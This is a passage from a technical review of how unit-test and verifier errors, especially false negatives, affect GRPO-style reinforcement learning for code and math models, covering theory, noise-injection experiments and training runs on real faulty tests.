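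Near mastery, the large-group formula exaggerates the harm from false negatives because it compares a run that has them with a clean run that few developers could achieve. The error in that clean run falls as 1/t² only if groups are large enough to contain some of the remaining failures. Once failures are rarer than about one per group, most clean groups contain only correct programs and contribute nothing to the update, so the error falls as 1/t even with perfect tests. False negatives still slow learning, but in groups of eight with an FNR of 20%, the speed levels off at about 64% of the speed with perfect tests. Rad and colleagues leave out this change in the average because they treat small groups as a source of random fluctuation around the large-group path.

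The formula also depends on the division by σ. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ. The advantage gap is then J, and the relative speed is also J at every accuracy and group size, so an FNR of 20% always slows learning by 20%.

### A penalty that moves the end point

Many versions of GRPO limit how far training can change the policy by penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

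With a KL penalty, false negatives change the end point as well as the speed. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back to the reference. In the two-option model, the balance is:

log-odds of final accuracy − log-odds of reference accuracy = (η / β) · (J / σ) · a(1 − a)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and *a* and σ on the right take their final values. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards, so accuracy settles closer to where it began. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and β is set so that training with error-free tests ends at 90%. With the same settings, an FNR of 20% lowers the final accuracy to 82% and an FNR of 40% to 77%, and more training doesn't close the gap.

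As β approaches zero, the final accuracy approaches 100% for any positive J, and the "rate, not fate" result holds again. Rad and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their training runs, as did Plesner and colleagues, so their experiments cannot show how much the penalty adds to the damage from false negatives.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect when the steps are very small. Plesner and colleagues point out that with ordinary steps, a clipped update does not shrink in proportion to J, so the speed formulas are approximations.

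### TinyV's learnability theorem

Xu and colleagues use the KL divergence differently, to measure how far the policy moves in one training step, a distance they call "learnability". According to their theorem, a policy trained on correct rewards moves further at every step than one trained on rewards with false negatives. They conclude that false negatives slow convergence.

The proof covers GRPO with a KL penalty. It assumes that the pass rate rises throughout clean training but never doubles in a single step. It also relies on a lemma that the pass rate is always higher under clean training than under training with false negatives. Xu and colleagues say that the lemma follows from the definition of a false negative, but the definition guarantees this only for a single fixed policy, some of whose correct answers fail. The lemma compares two policies that were trained differently, and the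 one trained with false negatives may have learned to write answers that the verifier accepts. The lemma is also close to what the theorem is supposed to establish.

The algebra also has a gap. The proof obtains the other run's pass rates at two consecutive steps by subtracting the same amount from the clean pass rate at each step. This works only if the two runs differ by the same amount at both steps, an assumption Xu and colleagues do not list. If false negatives slow learning, the difference should grow early in training and then shrink.

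Even a complete proof would not show that clean training improves accuracy faster, because a policy can move far without improving, for example by quickly learning a mistake. A policy that has nearly mastered its task also moves very little, while a slower one is still catching up. This is why the run with false negatives eventually takes larger steps in Rad and colleagues' large-group model without a KL penalty. TinyV's count of all-zero groups is better evidence that false negatives harm training than its theorem is.

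### Errors that a whole group shares

The results so far assume that the verifier's errors are independent across rollouts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) tested this assumption in mathematics, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 means that errors do not tend to occur together and 1 means that each group's answers are either all misjudged or all judged correctly. At this correlation, eight answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and above 0.6 for answers with square roots or intervals.

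Part of this correlation may come from differences between problems. If a verifier makes many errors on some problems and few on others, errors will cluster by group even when they are independent within each problem. Xin did not separate this effect from correlation within problems. Either one is a problem for a theory that describes a whole dataset with one FNR.

Shared errors are not necessarily more harmful on average than independent ones. In one of their experimental designs, Plesner and colleagues decide once per group whether to reject all of its correct programs. With no false positives, a 20% FNR of this kind erases the update from one group in five, so the average speed is 80% of the noise-free speed at every accuracy. With independent rejections in groups of eight, the average speed is slightly higher at 10% accuracy and lower at 99% accuracy.

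This comparison assumes that the error is redrawn each time training visits a problem. A problem that loses its rewards on one visit will then probably keep them on the next, whereas a wrong expected answer causes the same error on every visit.

### Errors that stay with one problem

GRPO compares programs only with others written for the same problem, so each problem has its own J. Averaging J over a dataset can hide problems on which the model cannot learn or gets worse.

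The leap-year task has a wrong expected answer, so its test rejects every correct program and the FNR is 100%. If the test also rejects every wrong program, J is zero and so is every reward in every group. But a group might contain five correct programs, two that fail for ordinary reasons, and one that passes because it makes the same leap-year mistake as the reference solution. The passing program then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. One of the three wrong programs passes, so the FPR in this group is 1/3 and J is −1/3. As training makes the leap-year mistake more common among wrong programs, the FPR rises and J falls further.

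Suppose a training set has 100 equally difficult problems, of which 80 have perfect tests and 20 have wrong expected answers that no correct program matches. The average FNR is 20% and the average J is 0.8. If the errors were random, the policy would eventually master all 100 problems, though somewhat more slowly. With these tests, it can master 80 at full speed but gets no reward for solving the other 20. If it sometimes produces the wrong answers those tests expect, training lowers its accuracy on the 20, even though the average J is still high. Egashira and colleagues likewise argue that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, training in that area can at best plateau.

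The audits suggest that very low values of J are common in some datasets. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replayed CodeContests submissions, the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, so J is at most 0.1 on those problems.

The shortest-path test violates a different assumption of Rad and colleagues' bandit model, which allows for several correct approaches to a problem but gives each the same chance of rejection. The test rejects only the correct programs that visit C first, so J rises as the policy learns to visit B first. A formula with a fixed J can't account for this recovery, just as one with an average J can't account for the permanent loss on the leap-year task.

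The bandit model also treats every problem separately, although a single network learns from all of them. Training on date problems with sound tests could improve the policy's handling of leap years and partly offset the effect of the problem with faulty tests. The faulty problem could also teach the network a mistake that it repeats on other problems. The formulas do not give the size of either effect.

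Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse persistent errors but leave out false negatives by assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response. They prove that nobody can tell from the verifier's scores which accepted responses are wrong, because an accepted response gets the same score whether it is right or wrong. Similarly, a group's rewards may all be zero because the problem is too hard for the policy or because its expected answer is wrong, so nobody can work out a problem's J from the rewards alone. Methods that adjust the update for known error rates therefore need other evidence of those rates.

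## Experiments that inject random rejections

The speed formulas need error rates that nobody can work out from the rewards of an ordinary training run. An injection experiment avoids the problem because the researchers create the errors themselves. They run every rollout through a test suite they trust, then overturn some of the verdicts at random before the training algorithm receives them:

```python
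if passes_all_tests(program):            # trusted verdict
    reward = 0 if random() < FNR else 1
else:
    reward = 1 if random() < FPR else 0
```

The researchers train the policy on these altered rewards, then score it on held-out problems with the unaltered tests, which supply the oracle reward. They also train a second policy with both error rates set to zero. Any difference between the two policies' scores comes from the injected errors or from chance.

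The trusted tests may have faults too. Plesner and colleagues checked theirs against the reference solutions, but this check misses some faults. Those faults also affect the clean run, so these experiments measure the damage from the added errors.

Few researchers have injected random rejections into reinforcement learning on code. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026. Their table of training outcomes lists only two studies that flip unit-test rewards at random, one by Rad and colleagues and one by Plesner and colleagues.

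### False negatives and false positives at the same J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. Training used groups of 8 rollouts and lasted 1,410 steps, about two passes through the problems. The injected errors were independent, so one correct program in a group could lose its reward while an identical one kept it. The researchers trained five models for each setting and measured pass@1, the share of 594 held-out problems that a model solves on the first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

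| Injected errors | J | Pass@1 after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| FNR 10%, FPR 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| FNR 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| FPR 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| FNR 50%, FPR 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| FNR 50%, FPR 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

With 70% of correct programs rejected, the policy achieved 40% of the clean run's gain. With 70% of wrong programs accepted, it achieved 23%, although J was the same. The two settings differ by 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. Each figure is an average over five runs, but the results table has no standard deviations, so the ranking is tentative.

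The advantage gap, J/σ, predicts this ranking. J is 0.3 in both settings, so the gap depends on σ. At 12.8% accuracy, false negatives leave only 3.8% of programs with a reward, all of them correct, so σ is 0.19. With false positives, 74% of programs are rewarded, most of them wrong, and σ is 0.44. The gap is therefore about 1.6 with false negatives and 0.7 with false positives.

Those figures assume very large groups. Bay and Yearick's identity gives the speed for groups of 8, the size used here:

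| Injected errors | Predicted speed, very large groups | Predicted speed, groups of 8 | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR 10%, FPR 20% | 52% | 61% | 73% |
| FNR 70% | 52% | 33% | 40% |
| FPR 70% | 23% | 27% | 23% |

(All figures are relative to clean training, and the predictions are for a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time.)

The large-group formula wrongly ranks the first two settings as equal. The formula for groups of 8 ranks all three correctly, but it gives false negatives only a small advantage over false positives. Neither formula should match the measurements exactly, because real problems vary in difficulty and the researchers measured accuracy on problems outside the training set.

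Rad and colleagues cite their late-stage theory in support, but it implies the opposite. The theory also describes a policy that has nearly mastered its task, whereas the best policy here solved 21% of the problems.

The speed formulas for the two error types cross at 50% accuracy. On problems the policy solves more than half the time, false negatives should do more damage than false positives at the same J. The ranking in this experiment is therefore evidence about problems that are hard for the policy, and it may reverse for a stronger model or an easier dataset.

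The experiment also tests whether learning changes direction at J = 0. Accuracy barely changed at J = 0 and fell when J was negative, as the theory predicts, but the fall was much larger than predicted. At J = −0.1, the formula for groups of 8 gives backward learning at about 8% of clean speed, enough to lose roughly half a point of accuracy. The policy lost nearly all its accuracy and solved about one problem in 594. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off at 4,000 tokens and scores as zero. If so, both the injected errors and the errors from truncation contributed to the collapse.

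The runs are too short to show whether errors change only the rate of learning or also the final accuracy. Accuracy was still rising in every setting with a positive J, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about its final level. At a third of the speed of training without injected errors, the policy with a 70% FNR would need roughly three times as many steps to reach 20.8%.

### Errors shared by a group

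Plesner and colleagues used a smaller and easier dataset. They trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP, giving partial credit for each of a problem's three tests, and scored it the same way on 90 validation problems. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with clean rewards raised the score to about 0.89.

In the main experiment, a random draw decides for each group of 16 rollouts whether to reverse all its test results. Every pass then becomes a fail and every fail a pass, so the FNR and the FPR are always equal. These are average scores from two evaluations late in training, with the difference from clean training in points:

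| Share of groups reversed | Runs | Late score | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
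| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At rejection rates up to 20%, the observed loss is less than one point. The intervals include losses of about three points at 20% and four at 5%, where there were only three runs. They reflect variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. A loss of three points would still be small compared with the total gain of 40.

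With random rejections at 40%, the best pass@1 (here, the chance that one attempt passes all three tests) was 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes was 0.894 in both cases. The policy could still solve as many problems, but less reliably.

Plesner and colleagues then kept the error rate at 10% and varied which results the errors reversed. Each cell below gives the best score during training, then the final score, with the number of runs in brackets. GLM4 9B is another open model.

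| What one error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900, 0.884 (4) | 0.905, 0.884 (3) |
| All results of the group | 0.891, 0.883 (6) | 0.900, 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.893, 0.881 (2) | 0.891, 0.869 (1) |
| All tests of one rollout | 0.864, 0.863 (2) | 0.866, 0.835 (1) |
| One test of one rollout | 0.854, 0.852 (2) | 0.875, 0.864 (1) |

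In both models, errors that affect single rollouts lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by the group lowered it by at most 1.4 points. Most cells come from one or two runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But the pattern is the same in both models, and the way GRPO computes advantages gives a reason to expect it.

Reversing a whole group replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage but leaves the group's standard deviation the same. If this happens on a fraction p of visits to a problem, the average update is 1 − 2p times its size without reversals, whatever the policy's accuracy. At p = 10%, nine updates push in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction, so the average update is 80% of that size. The derivation ignores clipping and assumes that every answer contains code to test.

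Reversing the rewards of individual rollouts changes their ranking within the group. For example, if all 16 programs in a group are correct, clean rewards give each a 1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO changes nothing. Reversing the whole group's rewards makes them all 0, so the advantages are still zero. But if each program has an independent 10% chance of rejection, there is an 81% chance that at least one is rejected. If exactly one is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26, so GRPO strongly discourages a correct program.

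Such groups become common as the policy improves. At 90% accuracy, with all-or-nothing rewards and groups of 16, a 10% error rate cuts the average update to about 68% of its clean size if the errors affect single rollouts, and to 80% if they reverse whole groups. Single-rollout errors also push the policy at random toward some programs and away from others that are equally good.

The same reasoning explains why an error on one test does little harm when every rollout shares it. If all the programs are correct, they all lose a third of their reward and still have equal rewards. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains on synthetic contest problems, relies on a similar argument for real errors. About 5% of its tests have wrong expected outputs, but the eight rollouts in a group share the same tests and earn partial credit, so a loss they all share can partly cancel. *X-Coder* notes that errors do not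 cancel if they depend on the solution. This cancellation also requires partial credit, because under an all-or-nothing reward one wrong expected output gives every correct program zero.

### Why the asymmetric sweep cannot rank the errors

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations with one run each. These are the best scores:

| | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
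|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR 5%** | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| **FNR 15%** | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| **FNR 30%** | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| **FNR 40%** | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| **FNR 50%** | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

With a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, the policy reached 0.896, close to the clean score of 0.900. With the two rates swapped, it reached 0.878. Plesner and colleagues show that their design cannot support the conclusion that false negatives are the milder error.

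For each group, the software makes two independent random draws. The first decides, with probability FNR, whether to fail everything that passed. The second decides, with probability FPR, whether to pass everything that failed. There are four possible results:

- If neither error occurs, the advantages are correct.
- If only the first occurs, every program scores 0 and all advantages are zero.
- If only the second occurs, every program scores 1 and all advantages are zero.
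- If both occur, every advantage has the wrong sign.

Either error alone therefore erases the update. With rates of 50% and 5% in either order, 47.5% of groups keep their correct advantages, 50% lose them and 2.5% have them reversed. Exchanging the rates therefore changes nothing about the distribution of updates. (Answers without a code block complicate this slightly, because they keep a separate penalty, but the difference is negligible.)

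The gap between 0.896 and 0.878 must then be almost entirely due to chance. The table has ten such mirrored pairs, whose scores differ by 1.3 points on average and by up to 2.6. Each pair is effectively a repeated run of the same experiment, so these differences indicate how much any single score in the table could vary by chance.

The table does show that false negatives do very little harm on this dataset, even when they erase about half of all groups. Training visits every problem roughly 33 times in about 260 steps of 48 problems each. A problem that loses its rewards on half of those visits still gets about 16 useful ones, and more than that seems unnecessary even in the clean run.

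These repeat visits also help explain the difference between the two studies. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, reversing 30% of groups gave a J of 0.4 and reduced a 40-point gain by 2 points. Rad and colleagues' policies lost more than half of their gain at a J of 0.3. Those policies trained on each problem about twice and got no partial credit, and the errors affected single rollouts. Rad and colleagues also stopped training long before the clean run had levelled off, so any slowdown in learning showed up as lower accuracy.

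Repetition may also explain why performance drops between reversal rates of 30% and 40%. Over 33 visits per problem, fewer than one problem in 100 receives more reversed updates than correct ones at a 30% rate, compared with about one in eight at 40%.

A low FNR doesn't guarantee good training either. Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with language models that judged whether each test would pass. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704 and the one trained with the larger judge at 0.871. The smaller judge was more often wrong when it reported a pass. The cause of the gap is unclear, however, because each judge was used in only one run and graded a different policy's programs.

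### Conflicting results from mathematics

There are more experiments on mathematics, and their results conflict more. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the rewards of all answers to a randomly chosen share of questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the model's best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean training and about 5% before training. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

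Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they believed that errors in single answers would only slow learning and barely affect the final result. They report no experiment testing this, and the comparison by Plesner and colleagues contradicts it for code. However, the training algorithms differ. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which does not compare the answers within a group, so a question whose correct answers all score 0 still produces an update. Under GRPO it produces none. Shared errors in uniform groups are therefore harmless under GRPO and its relatives, but this need not hold under PPO.

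El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reversed the verdicts on individual answers in mathematics, and some of the losses in accuracy were large. Under Dr. GRPO, with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, Qwen3-4B scored 39.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.2% after clean training. With rates of 40% and 30%, it scored 24.9%. But Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6% at those higher rates, almost the same as its clean score of 52.8%.

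J was 0.3 for both models at the higher rates, so J alone cannot predict the loss. Part of the damage may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, for a fixed number of passes, and with a KL penalty, which in theory lowers the end point. In a short check that restored clipping, the accuracy of the model trained on faulty rewards rose by about 6 points. These experiments also mix the two error types, so they don't measure the effect of false negatives separately.

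Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its best score was 70.21%, close to the result with correct rewards, although performance later declined. They conclude that the model had learned most of the mathematics before reinforcement learning, which mainly brought out useful habits. If so, models in these experiments may appear to tolerate faulty rewards because much of their improvement did not depend on accurate ones.

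Something similar may have happened in the MBPP experiment. Plesner and colleagues subtract 0.25 when an answer has no code block, and they never reverse this penalty. Many early answers ran out of tokens before producing any code. With half of the groups reversed, the test results carried no useful information, but the policies' best scores still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The policies may have learned from the penalty to finish their answers. The researchers say they cannot separate improvements in formatting from improvements in programming, so the losses at lower error rates may be small partly because the errors did not affect the penalty.

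### Limits of redrawn errors

Of these experiments, only the 70% setting from Rad and colleagues tests random false negatives alone, and that rate is far above the 5% estimated from *CodeAssay*. The main sweep by Plesner and colleagues always adds an equal rate of false positives, and their asymmetric sweep cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of error. For moderate rates such as 10% or 20% without false positives, the effect on code training has only been predicted from the formulas.

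The models in both code studies have 3 to 9 billion parameters and write one short program per problem. Neither study trained an agent that edits a repository over many steps. Each rollout of such an agent takes much more compute, so developers cannot as easily make up for lost rewards by sampling more.

The policy also has nothing to learn from an injected rejection, unlike one from a real test that demands two decimal places.

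The largest difference from real tests is that the software redraws the errors each time training visits a problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* criticises existing analyses of faulty rewards for assuming such redrawn or symmetric errors. In the MBPP experiment with 20% of groups reversed, a typical problem gets about 26 correct updates and 7 reversed ones, so the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones. If the tests for 20% of the problems were permanently wrong instead, the average error rate would be similar, but about 75 problems would give faulty rewards on all 33 visits, and more training would repeat those errors instead of averaging them out.

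## Training runs with real faulty tests

A fault in a real test is tied to a particular problem, so it recurs every time training samples that problem and often affects every correct program in the group. If no rollout passes the test, the problem is wasted. If a few pass, perhaps because they repeat the reference solution's mistake or happen to choose a function name that the task never gave, GRPO favours them over the correct programs that failed, which misdirects the updates. Training runs on real data give some idea of how much harm wasted problems and misdirected updates each cause.

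### Adding suspect contest problems

The most direct experiment on code is in NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025). Chen, Yang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 8,520 programming-contest problems, after removing likely sources of false negatives. To test the effect of those sources, they added problems whose tests they could not verify and problems whose official solution failed the supplied tests. The policy then settled at a worse level, and its accuracy on the evaluation problems stopped improving.

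Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy stops using correct algorithms when faulty tests reject them. For example, if a faulty test keeps rejecting programs that use a segment tree, a data structure for fast queries over ranges, the policy would use segment trees less often and later fail evaluation problems that need one.

Faulty tests could make the policy unlearn a correct algorithm only on problems where some other program passed, such as a flawed shortcut that reproduces the wrong expected output. The reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty, so a problem on which every rollout failed contributed nothing to the update.

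Chen and colleagues do not report whether accuracy suffered most on evaluation problems that need the same algorithms as the faulty training problems, which would be one way to test the hypothesis. They also do not give the share of suspect problems in the training data or say how many times they repeated the run, so readers cannot link the plateau to a particular error rate. Some of the unverified tests may also have been too weak, in which case false positives contributed to the plateau. But when the researchers deliberately added problems with weak tests, accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training instead of levelling off.

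In theory, random false negatives slow learning but do not lower the final level of performance when there is no KL penalty. A plateau therefore suggests that persistent errors behave differently from random ones, although very slow improvement can look like a plateau in a short run.

### The supply of usable groups

GRPO learns only from usable groups, which contain both accepted and rejected rollouts. The best measurements of how real false negatives reduce the number of usable groups come from mathematics. In the training runs where Xu and colleagues had language models recheck the answers, the rule-based verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts on average. If half of the rollouts were correct, the false negative rate was 40%.

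Early in training, as the theory section noted, the verifier found no correct answer in 50% of groups, compared with 35% after rechecking. So 65% of groups contained a correct answer, but almost a quarter of those were scored as complete failures. If few groups were entirely correct, about 50 in every 100 were usable instead of about 65. A developer who replaces unusable groups would have to sample 30% more groups to fill the same batch.

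The errors seem to have clustered on particular problems. Training used each problem 12 times, with eight rollouts each time, for a total of 96 rollouts per problem. Random rejections at this rate would have affected almost every problem that the policy solved more than a few times. By the end of training, however, at least one correct answer had been rejected on only 46.7% of the problems with one base model and 50.5% with another. Some of the remaining problems were probably too hard for the policy, but random errors are unlikely to have missed half of the set.

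This percentage is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the policy's answer formats had stayed the same. Xu and colleagues interpret its steady rise as a sign that the policy was trying more varied formats. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was about 2.6 points higher when Xu and colleagues added a second verifier to recover the rejected answers.

### Coding agents on repository tasks

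Zhang and colleagues followed their audit of SWE-Gym with controlled training runs. They used Qwen3.5-9B, the 9-billion-parameter model from the audit, and trained it on different sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set kept SWE-Gym's task statements and tests. The audit had rejected 142 of its tasks (28%) because their tests fail correct fixes.
- The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, 42 of them after the researchers had added a missing requirement to the statement.
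- The filtered set was like the original one, except that the researchers replaced the 77 tasks that the untrained model had never solved in eight attempts with tasks it sometimes solved.

The original and audited sets were about equally difficult, since the untrained model solved 48.3% and 49.8% of attempts on them. Each run lasted 80 steps and passed through its set about two and a half times, with eight rollouts per task. The researchers trained three models on each set and evaluated them on tasks from other repositories:

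| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Average gain, points | Usable groups | Usable groups from faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | | | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 | 61.6% | 20% |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 | 70.8% | 20% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 | 65.9% | none known |

Training on the original tasks produced about a third of the gain that training on the audited tasks did. On each benchmark alone, the results of the two groups of runs overlap. Averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any of the three runs on original tasks. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

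The runs also help distinguish problems that waste computation from those that misdirect updates. The untrained model had never solved 57 of the 142 faulty tasks. These accounted for 11.1% of all groups but 0.9% of usable ones, so they mostly wasted computation. Their average reward stayed at 0.8% with further training, compared with 7.6% for the never-solved tasks in the audited set.

One of the 57 tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue is a request for pagination, which means returning a long list in pages, in a function that lists accounts. The test also requires pagination in a second function, which the issue never mentions. Zhang and colleagues have detailed records of 40 rollouts from five visits to this task. Thirty of the rollouts failed only the test of the second function. Four of the five groups were all-zero. In the fifth, one rollout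 also changed the second function and passed, so GRPO rewarded it for doing more than the issue required.

The untrained model sometimes solved the other 85 faulty tasks, and these had far more influence on training. They made up 16.6% of the original set and supplied 19.5% of its usable groups. For 20 of them, the researchers could remove every faulty assertion from the tests. They then reran the corrected tests on the rollouts that had scored 0, and 30% passed. Of the 49 usable groups, 26 contained at least one rollout that now passed, so GRPO had penalised a program in each of them that failed only faulty assertions.

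The filtered set removes most of the waste but keeps these tasks. All-zero groups fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, and the policy had more usable groups than with either other set. It gained only 0.9 points on average, partly because of one poor run. Without that run, the gain would be 2.3 points, more than with the original tasks but less than with the audited ones.

The timing of the loss also suggests that the updates were misdirected. Every ten steps, Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on 100 separate tasks. The untrained model solved 46.8% of them. With the original training tasks, the score rose to 52.5% at step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. With the audited tasks, it ended at 53.0%. The benchmark scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint on those 100 tasks, so they leave out most of this decline.

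Even without its faulty tasks, the original set supplied about three-quarters as many usable groups as the audited set. A shortage of that size would slow learning but should not reverse it. The audited set also drew a larger share of its usable groups from never-solved tasks with fair tests, which can start to earn rewards as the policy improves. These tasks supplied 6.9% of its usable groups, while never-solved tasks of all kinds supplied only 2.6% of the original set's. Zhang and colleagues say that their runs cannot separate the benefit of hard tasks with fair tests from the benefit of removing misleading rewards.

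Two other comparisons also show that task quality matters, but they don't separate false negatives from false positives. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once on 7,500 tasks that an automated review had accepted and once on 7,500 that it had rejected. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison. By step 250, it had also solved 35.3% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 23.8% for the other model. But about half of all the tasks the review rejected had tests that were too weak, so false positives may explain much of the difference.

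*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar filter that removes tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that do not match them. Training on the filtered data improved scores on two repository benchmarks and left the SWE-bench Verified score about the same. This filter, too, removes both kinds of error.

### Wrong reference queries

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied Text2SQL, another task in which the outputs are programs. The model turns a question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The verifier runs the model's query and a reference query, and gives a reward of 1 if the results match.

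Suppose the task is to count the customers who placed an order last year, but the reference query counts orders instead. If some customers ordered more than once, a correct query returns a smaller number and fails, while a query with the same mistake passes.

Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 problems from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset. One researcher corrected each problem and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372 problems (62%). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original sample and the corrected one. Each run made ten passes, with 16 rollouts per problem in each pass, so a wrong reference was used to grade 160 rollouts. On a separately corrected benchmark, models trained on the original sample had 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than those trained on the corrected one.

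This is strong evidence that real human errors can do serious damage, because the loss appeared in all five models and the researchers evaluated them with corrected answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives, since a wrong reference also rewards queries that repeat its mistake. Some wrong references may do no harm if they return the right result on the database in use.

The original sample also had only 228 sound problems, while the corrected one had 600. Training on those 228 alone would help show whether the models did worse because they had too few sound problems or because they learned the mistakes in the others.

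Zhu and Kang's experiments in mathematics suggest that training can be less effective when a policy learns the mistakes in its answer keys. They trained the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using its own wrong answers as the keys. The policy could easily reproduce these answers, and it earned 149% more reward than with correct keys. But its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct keys, and about the same as after training that rewarded only the answer format.

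They also tried random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys. A correct answer almost never matches such a key, so the FNR was close to 100%. Most groups should have received only zero rewards and therefore been harmless, yet the policy ended up 6.7 to 27.8% less accurate than the untrained model. The few groups that did contain a reward may explain this. When one of 16 answers matches a random key by chance, it gets an advantage of +3.87, even though it is almost certainly wrong. If hardly anything else earns a reward, these chance matches can dominate training.

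### A contrast with false positives

Persistent errors do not always cause measurable damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a preregistered experiment on real tests that accept wrong programs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 250 MBPP tasks, in five runs with the original tests and five with the extra tests from MBPP+. After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. When all the models were graded with the extra tests on held-out tasks, those trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher).

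Training improved accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, so there was little gain for faulty tests to reduce. A deficit of 0.74 points, at the edge of the interval, would be about a third of the average gain.

The audit of these runs found that the extra tests also reject some correct programs. The experiment therefore compares rewards with many false positives to rewards with some false negatives. The similar scores could mean that both kinds of error did little harm, or that they did about the same amount of harm.

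Results for repository tasks conflict. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks on which a plausible but wrong patch had earned full reward. The policy trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the old tests did not exceed 55.5% in its first 350 steps. Zhang and colleagues also added tests to their audited set but detected no change in benchmark scores. Their new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. That may have been too little to affect the scores.

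### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two papers reach opposite conclusions in their titles. Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of up to 15% of groups and found that their policies' best scores stayed within two points of clean training, so they conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive and argue that earlier claims of robustness are invalid.

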